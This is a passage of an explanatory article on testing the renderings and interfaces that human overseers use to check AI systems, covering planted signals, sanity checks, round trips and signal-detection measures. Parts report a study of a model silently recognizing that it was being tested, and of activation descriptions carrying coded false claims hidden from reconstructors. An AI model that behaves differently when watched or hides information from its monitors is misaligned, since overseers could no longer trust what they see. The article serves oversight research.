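One remedy is to ask for the judgment later. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) had evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, such as whether a recommended product had the feature the customer wanted. Chatbots trained on these later ratings helped people achieve their goals more often than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. This works only if the simulated consequences are realistic and include the harm. If a simulation of the vault showed evaluators only the camera's view, they would still believe the diamond was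 safe.

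## Checking the rendering against the data

A tester who creates or alters the data knows what the rendering should show, without having to perceive infrared light or read activations. In the same way, someone who sets up the scene in a vault knows whether the diamond is there, even though people watching through a camera can be fooled. Planted signals are a sensible first test because they can check every stage at once. Narrower tests can then look for other faults.

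### Planted signals

A planted signal is a known case that a tester inserts into the data. To plant a methane plume, for example, a tester can take a real scene and reduce the light in each band by the amount the gas would absorb. The tester then looks for the plume in the prepared data, the AI system's detections, the finished picture and the overseer's report. If the plume disappears, the tester knows at which stage it was lost. The earlier the tester inserts the signal, the more stages the test covers. A plume drawn on the finished picture would test only the overseer, much as fictional threats on an X-ray screen test airport screeners.

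The best-known case comes from LIGO, a US observatory that looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time. In 2010, before anyone had detected such a wave, a few members of LIGO and its European partner Virgo had permission to add fake signals in secret. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. This tested the instrument as well as the software.

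The scientists' colleagues planted the signal that arrived on September 16. The scientists noticed it within about a minute. They knew it might be fake but treated it as real. They calculated that noise would produce such a strong match only once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They learned the signal was fake on March 14, 2011, when they opened a sealed envelope in front of 300 people.

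According to a LIGO talk (2017), secrecy about the injection was valuable because some scientists hoped for a Nobel Prize and others expected a fake, and the uncertainty gave both groups a reason to doubt themselves. The secrecy depended on trust, however. According to another LIGO document, any member willing to break the rules could have found evidence of the injection.

The analysts found the planted signal but misidentified its source. It was meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but they took it for two black holes merging in a different part of the sky. The software that generated the signal had used an outdated model of the merger and reversed the signal's sign at one detector. When the analysts allowed for these errors, their methods gave the right answer. Testers should therefore check planted signals as carefully as they check the rendering.

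An earlier planted signal shows how a sensible precaution can lead analysts to miss something. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the signal arrived during heavy seismic activity at LIGO's Louisiana site, and a data-quality rule removed that period from the main list of candidates. A search with looser rules found it, but only after the organizers had revealed the planted signal, so the test couldn't show whether the analysts would have recognized it on their own.

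Testers also need to record what they plant. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalyzed old LIGO data with modern software and found an apparent merger of two neutron stars from June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong about once in 1.2 billion years. The candidate was another planted signal, missing from the public list and LIGO's internal records. The team identified it from a record of the currents used to move a mirror.

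The spectrogram of this signal showed a burst of noise at the time of the supposed merger and no trace of the rising tone that a merger produces. An overseer judging by eye might have dismissed the candidate as noise, but the software had correctly detected a signal that the spectrogram didn't show.

### What 60 planted signals can prove

Suppose a tester plants 60 plumes and the overseer reports all of them. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

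m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If a test plants 60 signals and none is missed, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than about 5%, because a higher rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of planted signals gives a quick approximation of this limit. With one miss in 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 signals without a miss.

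Astronomers use the same reasoning when they find nothing. In Fong and colleagues' formula, the highest plausible rate of mergers, at 90% confidence, is 2.303 divided by the product of the volume of space searched and the length of the search. The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, and it plays the same role as the 3 in the approximation.

The limit applies only to signals like those planted. If all 60 were strong plumes over desert, the overseer could still miss every faint plume over a wetland. If the overseer did miss them all, and they made up half of all real plumes, the true miss rate would be at least 50% despite the perfect score. Planting all 60 in one scene would also weaken the result, because one favorable background could explain every success.

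If the tester makes the fake plumes with the same target spectrum that the matched filter looks for, the filter could do better on them than on real gas, whose spectrum may differ. LIGO avoided this problem by accident because it used an outdated model, so the analysts had to find a signal that didn't quite match their own models. A tester can avoid it deliberately by using a different model of the gas or by releasing real gas.

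### Empty data

A tester can measure misses by planting signals in the data, and false alarms by rendering data that contain no signal and checking whether the result still looks meaningful.

Nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves, so Abadie and colleagues simulated data without real signals by shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both sites almost together, so a match between shifted records should be a coincidence. The first 100 shifts produced no match as strong as the September signal, but from this the team could conclude only that such coincidences happen less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which was equivalent to about 200,000 years of observation. This produced five matches at least as strong as the signal, or one in 40,000 years. After the team allowed for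 the six categories of event they had searched, the rate was about one in 7,000 years.

All five matches paired the planted signal at one detector with noise at the other. The supposedly empty data therefore still contained half of the signal, which made the signal look less exceptional than it was. When the team removed eight seconds of data around the signal, no match was as strong. A methane tester could make the same mistake by using "clean" scenes that contain undiscovered leaks.

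Empty data can also expose a faulty analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons. If an analysis makes 1,000 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it will produce 50 false positives on average.

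### Randomized models and heat maps

Some renderings are supposed to show how an AI system reached its answer. A heat map, for example, colors the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's decision. Testing a heat map on a classifier that has learned nothing is like testing other renderings on empty data. If that classifier's heat map looks the same as the trained one's, the map can't be showing what the trained classifier learned.

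Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this in two ways. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until every layer was random. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

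Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's score, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a later layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the calculation, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the classifier.

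For two other methods, integrated gradients and one that multiplies the gradient by the image, the result depended on the display. The outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers were randomized, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled almost immediately. A map that shows only the size of each value would hide this change, while a diverging color scale could reveal it.

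Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise can get excellent scores, because the maps from before and after randomization have nothing in common. They also pointed out that randomizing only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers filter out a lake in the background, an accurate map should not highlight it before or after randomization. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient at identifying regions whose removal would change the classifier's output.

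*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. It used images containing both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

The original test is still useful despite these objections. A map that stays the same when every layer is random still needs an explanation, and intact lower layers can't be the reason. The test is best used to identify suspect methods, which can then be checked on a task where the tester knows which part of the image matters. Researchers still use it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), for example, combines randomized layers with shuffled pixels.

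Tests on untrained models have also cast doubt on some ways of describing language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people or software can label each feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the labels often scored about as well for untrained language models as for trained ones.

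In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. This shows that a high score is weak evidence that the trained features are meaningful. It doesn't prove that they are meaningless, because the rest of each autoencoder could still learn.

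### Changes that should show

The next test is to alter the data in a way that matters and see whether the rendering changes. A tester with a methane image could double the amount of gas, move the plume away from the pipe or replace the gas with a road surface that absorbs similar light. These are the changes α from the equation for judging a rendering, and a tester should take them from the list of differences the overseer needs to see.

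A common check for a heat map is to remove the highlighted parts of the image first. If those parts drove the classifier's answer, its confidence should fall quickly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) did this with a classifier of breast MRI scans. The table shows the classifier's average confidence over the whole removal process, so lower numbers are better.

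| Order of removal | Painted black | Painted white | Set to the scan's lowest value | Excluded from the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

When the team painted patches black, the heat maps seemed hardly better than a random order, probably because the black was darker than anything in a real scan and so disrupted the classifier wherever it appeared. Excluding patches from the computation avoided this problem and revealed large differences between the methods. The same two methods did best each time, and the gaps between them were too small to matter. The classifier got only 57% of the test scans right, so the ranking might differ for a more accurate one.

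A tester can also change what a language model is likely to be thinking and check whether the description of its activations changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. They sampled 50 words from each transcript and counted it as showing recognition if the activation description for any of them indicated it. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions and above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned a test.

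Rewriting the evaluations to seem more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven cases. This fits the idea that the descriptions reflect recognition, but the rewritten text also looks less like a test, and the describing model may have responded to that. The team therefore also changed the activations directly, adding or subtracting a pattern associated with being tested, and the rate rose and fell as expected. This shows that the descriptions respond to that pattern, but not how often the model recognizes a test without this intervention.

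Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set a harder task with a known answer. They gave a model 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong answer in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work out from the description alone whether the square was the cause. Training the describer beyond the first 100 steps didn't improve the results, and neither did changes to the method that helped on most other tasks. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

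### Changes that should not show

A tester should also vary the random seed, the order of the records and any other settings that should not matter. The rendering should stay the same, or at least support the same decision.

Small differences are often unavoidable, so it helps to compare them with the effect of a real change:

ratio = (average difference after a change that matters) / (average difference after a change that doesn't).

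Suppose doubling the gas makes a plume 12 pixels longer on average, and using a new seed changes its length by 10. The gas has only 1.2 times the effect of the seed, so an overseer who sees a longer plume can't tell whether the leak grew. Bazzani and Mossing had this problem when they tested whether descriptions revealed that a model had made something up. Results varied so much between seeds that they didn't use the test to compare versions of their method.

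Some settings have no neutral value. To save time, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations for a stretch of words and described the average. Longer stretches made a secret word less likely to appear in the description, because its trace was strongest at one point in the text. But longer stretches also made fabrication easier to detect, until they exceeded the length of the fabricated passage. An overseer who sees only one setting could miss the secret word or the fabrication. As with t-SNE maps, a rendering that stays the same across settings can still be wrong.

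### Round trips

A round-trip test tries to reconstruct the data from the rendering. If the reconstruction is accurate, the rendering contains the information. If it fails, the rendering may be missing information, or the reconstruction program may not be good enough.

If a computer can recover the original data from a rendering, that doesn't show that a person can read the information in it. For example, a computer can tell a color level of 128 from 129, but a viewer can't. A picture with a million pixels and three color channels could hide one bit in each channel value, or 375 kilobytes in total. Networks that translate images into another style and back have sometimes passed this test by storing details of the original in patterns too faint for people to see.

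Information can be hidden in words too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in the descriptions that pass from their verbalizer to their reconstructor. They shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information probably wasn't hidden in the exact wording or order.

This test could miss a code made of false claims, because a paraphrase of a false claim is still false. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small models on invented stories and market scenes whose facts were known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on the verbalizer's false statements. Dingeto then gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. Between 8% and 23% of these coded statements affected its output, compared with 53–89% for the original reconstructor,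 while true statements kept their effect.

Dingeto also tested a published verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, a much larger model. Its descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims in them one at a time, only about 2% of the changes had a detectable effect on the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter. Even so, the score seems to depend mainly on the general topic, so an overseer shouldn't treat it as support for any particular detail.

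Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well without recovering most of the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The common features account for most of the variation, so a good reconstruction can leave out nearly all the rare ones, which may be the ones an overseer is looking for.

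Bazzani and Mossing found that with more training, reconstruction kept improving while descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period or the method a model had used on a math problem. They suggest that training replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more.

The descriptions were still useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about a writer's age group, native language or historical period, giving it either the text or descriptions of its own activations from that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The older methods that Li and colleagues tested did no better than a model given the text alone. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen, so the descriptions brought out evidence that a stronger reader could have found without them.

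### Independent renderings

The last test is to have another team, method or sensor produce a second rendering and compare it with the first. Agreement is strong evidence only if the two are unlikely to share an error.

Suppose two methods each raise a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes. If their errors are independent, both will raise one on the same scene 0.01% of the time. If half of each method's false alarms come from roads that trigger both, this rises to about 0.5%, or 50 times as often. The spectral fit for methane is a useful check on the filter image because it uses evidence that the image discards, but a fault in the EMIT sensor would affect both. A second satellite would help detect such a fault if it passed over before the gas blew away.

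LIGO's Hanford site once had two detectors that shared a vacuum system, so a disturbance there could affect both. Fong and colleagues' analysis assumed that each detector's noise was independent, so they left out the less sensitive one. Separate teams can also share errors. Several teams estimated the source of LIGO's planted signal, but comparing their answers couldn't have revealed the reversed sign, because they all used the same faulty data. The black hole teams also shared data, and they could see how similar their images were while adjusting their settings.

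Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups given the same brain scans and the same question reached different conclusions. An overseer who saw only one group's picture wouldn't have known how much it depended on that group's choices.

For descriptions of activations, the second method can be a probe, a simple program trained to detect one fact directly from the activations. Dingeto trained a small language model to keep chosen facts easy for probes to read. An adversary then edited descriptions so that they contained lies but could still be used to reconstruct the activations accurately. A probe ranked true claims above these lies 95% of the time, compared with 51% for the same kind of probe on an ordinary model (chance is 50%). The protection covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and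 adding it requires training the model further.

The table shows which failures each test can detect.

| Test | Important difference lost | Result depends on arbitrary choices | Detail or pattern that isn't in the data | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signals | Yes, for the kinds planted | Only if repeated with other settings | No | Yes, if the signal enters before the sensor |
| Empty data or a randomized model | No | Only if repeated with other settings | Yes | Sometimes, if the empty data come from the real sensor |
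| Changes that should show | Yes, for the changes tried | No | Sometimes, if a detail stays after its supposed cause is gone | No |
| Changes that should not show | No | Yes, for the choices varied | Sometimes, if the detail varies | No |
| Round trip | Yes, unless the information is there but unreadable | No | Rarely | No |
| Independent rendering | Yes, if the other rendering keeps it | Sometimes | Yes, unless both methods add it | Only with a different sensor |

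## Testing the people who use the rendering

A rendering can pass every test against the data and still lead to bad decisions, because an overseer has to notice the important difference, interpret it correctly and act on it. NASA's methane reviewers, for instance, left out many probable plumes that software later found in the same filter images. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence of a problem until there is enough to justify stepping in. Testers can use psychologists' standard measures for such tasks to score the overseer and the rendering together.

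### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose the invented pipeline company collects 200 old gas alerts whose causes it knows, 100 caused by leaks and 100 false. Some overseers judge the alerts with rendering A and others with rendering B.

| | Rendering A | Rendering B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks that got a crew (hits) | 80 | 95 |
| Leaks dismissed (misses) | 20 | 5 |
| False alerts that got a crew (false alarms) | 20 | 35 |
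| False alerts dismissed | 80 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 2.03 |
| Bias c | 0 | −0.63 |

The last two rows come from a simple model. Each alert gives the overseer some amount of evidence for a leak. The amounts follow one bell curve for false alerts and another, equally wide but further along, for leaks. The overseer sends a crew whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

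d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Bias is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A negative c means the overseer sends crews readily. For rendering B, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.35) is −0.385, so d′ = 2.03 and c = −0.63.

The difference matters a lot in practice. Of the company's 1,445 alerts, 450 are leaks, and dismissing a leak costs as much as 20 unnecessary trips.

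| | Rendering A | Rendering B | A crew for every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary trips | 199 | 348 | 995 |
| Leaks dismissed | 90 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Total cost, in trips | 1,999 | 798 | 995 |

Review using rendering A is worse than no review. Rendering B saves money, even though its users would be right about only 74% of these alerts, compared with 80% for users of A.

Part of the problem with rendering A is the overseers' threshold for sending a crew, which training or instructions can change. If they sent a crew on much weaker evidence, the model predicts they would catch 98% of leaks and send crews to 68% of false alerts, at a total cost of 818. A tester who looked only at costs might reject a usable rendering when the overseers only needed to be told how serious a missed leak is.

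With 100 alerts of each kind, the difference between sensitivities (d′) of 1.68 and 2.03 could easily be due to chance. Reaching the usual 5% significance level would take more than 300 of each. A perfect hit rate makes d′ infinite, so testers often add half a case to each of the four counts before calculating it.

### The line-up test

Hit rates require cases with known answers. A tester who has only one real data set and wants to know whether a pattern in it is more than chance can use a line-up, which Buja and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Statistical Inference for Graphics* and modeled on the police procedure. The tester makes 19 images from null data, in which the pattern can appear only by chance. To test for a link between two quantities, for example, the tester can shuffle the values of one of them. The tester then hides the real image at a random position among the 19, and a viewer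 picks the image that looks most different.

A viewer who guesses picks the real image 1 time in 20, or 5%. If n independent viewers take the test, the chance that at least k of them succeed by guessing is

P = Σ C(n, j) (1/20)ʲ (19/20)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where j runs from k to n and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j viewers out of n. With five viewers, the chance of no correct pick is 77.4% and the chance of exactly one is 20.4%. That leaves 2.3% for two or more.

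This figure depends on several assumptions:

- The viewers have never seen the real image and don't consult one another.
- The null data resemble the real data in every respect except the pattern under test.
- No label, legend or display setting gives the real image away.
- The viewers' choices are statistically independent.

The last of these usually fails when everyone sees the same 20 images. One image may be striking by luck, and if it is the real one, several viewers will pick it. In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people chose the real image. The formula above gives a chance of about 0.1% for that result, but the published figure, which allows for the dependence, is 1.7%. Two correct picks by five viewers of the same line-up are therefore weaker evidence than a 2.3% chance would be.

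Color can also spoil the test. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that some charts show the real data in one color and the null data in another, so viewers can tell them apart even when the data don't differ. Automatic display ranges could also give away the real image in a set of gas images. For instance, if it were the only one with a very bright pixel, the rest of it would look darker than the other images.

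What a success means depends on the null data. The tester should hide a picture of a leak among 19 pictures of false alerts, because overseers at the pipeline company have to tell the two apart. The leak would also stand out among 19 pictures of empty ground, but the overseers never have to make that distinction. Testers can also find out which of two designs is better by rendering the same data both ways and comparing how often viewers succeed, as *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) describes.

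The largest trial of the method covered here is *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023), in which 443 people made 7,974 judgments of line-ups. The images plotted the errors of a statistical model, which should look like random scatter if the model is right. Viewers as a group detected a curve in 32% of the line-ups that contained one, while a calculation designed to find curves detected it in 69%. For uneven scatter, the figures were 56% and 76%. But the viewers didn't need to know which pattern to look for, and the calculations often missed patterns they weren't designed to find.

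The paper describes people's lower sensitivity as an advantage, since tiny departures seldom matter in practice. That is reasonable for checking a statistical model, but an overseer looking for a faint leak could miss it, and so has reason to run the calculation as well.

Buja and colleagues also describe a companion test called the Rorschach. Viewers look at null images and say what they see, and any pattern they report is a false alarm. They mustn't know whether the set includes a real image, because people who knew there was nothing to find would stop looking carefully. This would be a simple way to learn which overseers see plumes in noise.

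### Airport X-ray screening

Airport security has tested people and renderings together for decades. Many baggage scanners use X-rays of two energies and compare how much of each gets through, which roughly indicates the material. The screen usually shows organic material in orange, metal in blue, and light metals or mixtures in green. Most explosives are organic, but so are chocolate and cheese, so the color can show a screener where to look but can't identify the item. Bombs inside laptops or phones are even harder to identify because, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, the harmless casing blurs both the shapes and the material cues.

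A better image doesn't always make up for a bag that is hard to inspect. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* compared a single X-ray view with a sequence of views from different angles. The extra views improved detection slightly, but taking the laptop out of the bag helped much more. Designers of renderings can easily forget that changing what is scanned is also an option.

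Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and rarity itself causes misses. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes the effect in baggage screening to a shift in how readily people report a target. In the bell-curve model, someone with a d′ of 3 would go from missing 7% of targets to 31% if c rose from 0 to 1, with no loss of ability to tell the images apart.

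To counter this, many airports insert pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images of real bags while screeners work. Screeners then see threats more often, learn right away whether they caught them, and build a record of hits and misses. The record covers only the kinds of threat inserted, though, and if a pasted image had a visible edge, it would test whether screeners can spot pasted images rather than threats. The pipeline company could use the same method on the scenes its detector didn't flag, where an overseer would find about one leak per 2,000 scenes. Adding simulated gas to the raw data would avoid the visible edge.

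The screeners' test in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* is a good model for other tests. In it, 124 certified screeners judged 128 bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or explosive material. Each of these items appeared once in an easy position and once rotated, and none came from the airport's training system, so screeners couldn't recognize them from training.

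That research also found a problem with d′. When instructions made screeners quicker to call a bag suspicious, their d′ fell, although their eyesight and skill were the same. The cause is that threats vary more than harmless bags do, so the two bell curves aren't equally wide. A corrected measure stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)],

with s, the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for threats, set to 0.6. For the two invented renderings, this gives 1.63 for A and 2.28 for B, a wider gap than before. It also makes A's rescue look doubtful. With s = 0.6, raising A's false-alarm rate to 68% would bring its hit rate to only 95%, and the total cost would be 1,143 trips instead of 818. That is worse than sending a crew to every alert. Testers should therefore measure overseers at more than one threshold, for example by asking how confident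 they are in each answer, before relying on a prediction from d′.

Airports have also introduced software that marks possible explosives for the screener. In 2019, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found only a few studies of how screeners work with such aids. The rarity of bombs is likely to cause trouble here too. If one bag in 100,000 held a bomb, and the software marked 90% of bombs and 5% of other bags, only about one alarm in 5,600 would be real. A screener could dismiss every alarm for years without making a visible mistake. Fictional threats would discourage this only if the software marked them. If the scanner added them after the software had run, screeners would learn from their feedback that threats appear in unmarked bags and that the marks don't help find them.

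### Heat maps and explanations

AI systems often come with a rendering of their reasons, such as a heat map over the part of an image that affected the answer. Such renderings can help when the AI is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave doctors chest X-rays with correct diagnostic advice. The doctors were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and included marks on the X-ray, and those who weren't radiologists gained the most. The marks had little effect on doctors' confidence. But all the advice was correct, so a doctor could have earned a perfect score by accepting all of it.

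*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and personnel staff. Wrong advice made their decisions about job applicants worse, and adding heat maps or charts made little difference. This is better evidence about oversight than the X-ray study, because an overseer is needed mainly when the AI is wrong. However, judging job applicants is very different from reading a sensor image.

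Warning people about an AI's weakness can also lead them to depart from correct advice. In *Be careful what you explain* (2023), Rieger, Manzey and colleagues had people estimate the amount of bacteria in a picture with help from an AI that was unreliable for one color. Those who knew about the weakness departed further from the AI's advice when that color appeared, but only when the advice was correct. They were no better at correcting the AI's errors. They knew when to be suspicious, but the warning gave them no way to check the advice.

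An explanation that merely persuades can appear to improve performance. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, overseers accept 80% of its right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and reject 45% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 85.5%, but the overseers catch a quarter fewer errors. Their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, measured by d′ with wrong answers as the signal, rises only from 1.09 to 1.16, so nearly all of the change is in their willingness to agree, which overall accuracy alone can't show.

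Making people think before they see the AI's answer seems more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*, such as asking for the person's own decision first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses an interface by asking its overseers which one they like could easily pick one that helps them less.

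Users' confidence is a poor substitute for a test, as the experiments with agents' records and rainbow color scales showed. Gaube and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that explanations don't guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. The studies above support that conclusion, but they don't show that explanations are useless. An explanation containing evidence that a person can check independently, such as a gas spectrum, may do better than a heat map. To find out, a test would have to include enough wrong AI answers.

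### What overseers need at work

An overseer who doubts a picture needs the measured values behind it, such as the number under the cursor and the pixel's full spectrum. A second view is most useful if it uses evidence that the main picture leaves out. Switching color scales can reveal a faint shape, but both scales show the same number for each pixel, so any error in that number appears in both.

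The software should also save the display range, color scale, model version and any random seed with each decision. If a dismissed alert turns out to be a leak, investigators can then reproduce what the overseer saw. Without that record, they can't tell whether the plume was invisible in the rendering or the overseer missed it, and these problems need different fixes.

Information helps overseers only if they can act on it. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, willingness and a workable way to intervene among the conditions for successful oversight. They also distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who watch for trends and can retrain the system, because an overseer who rejects the same false alert every day needs somebody who can fix its cause. When they tried their template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave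 a problem to the other. The framework came out of a seminar of specialists. Gaube and colleagues applied it to four fields but didn't measure whether oversight improved, so it is more useful as a checklist of possible failures than as evidence of what works.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed real overseers for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

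In week nine the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. The tutors valued the filter and the sharing most. But overseers who choose the conversations that interest them may skip dull ones with serious errors, a risk the study didn't measure, so some of the sample should stay random.

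The tutors remained unsure of their effect and, more fundamentally, still had no agreed standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed making opposite judgments about the same behavior in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but someone responsible for the system has to decide what it is. The measures in this section also depend on that decision, because counting hits and misses requires agreement on what an error is. The study was small, the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the researchers recorded how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught.

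Training should include cases with known answers and prompt feedback that distinguishes misses from false alarms. It should also include practice without the AI's answer, to guard against loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop.

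Overseers should be tested again whenever the model or sensor changes, even if the rendering stays the same. If a better gas detector stops flagging roads, for example, the remaining false alerts will look more like leaks, and the overseers' d′ may fall even though their skill and their screens haven't changed. Testing them on a sample of new alerts would show the drop. Including some old alerts, chosen from a set large enough that nobody remembers them, would show whether the drop came from a change in the overseers or in the cases.

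### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education, infrastructure and medical devices. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
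- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These duties don't apply yet. Under amendments published on EUR-Lex in 2026, they take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

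Article 14 requires correct interpretation but gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or method of testing. Technical standards could supply these, but only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. That standard concerns quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a difficult choice between checklists, which are simple but may prove little, and experiments with overseers, which take more resources and depend on the setting.

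The rule on automation bias is the weakest part for a designer of renderings. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act focuses on providers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. In the experiments with wrong advice, people who knew about an AI's weak spot still failed to correct its errors there, which is consistent with this argument. A provider could put a warning on the screen without making overseers any better at finding mistakes.

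For some systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Two people who look at the same misleading image are likely to make the same mistake, so the second person should work from a different rendering or from the original photographs.
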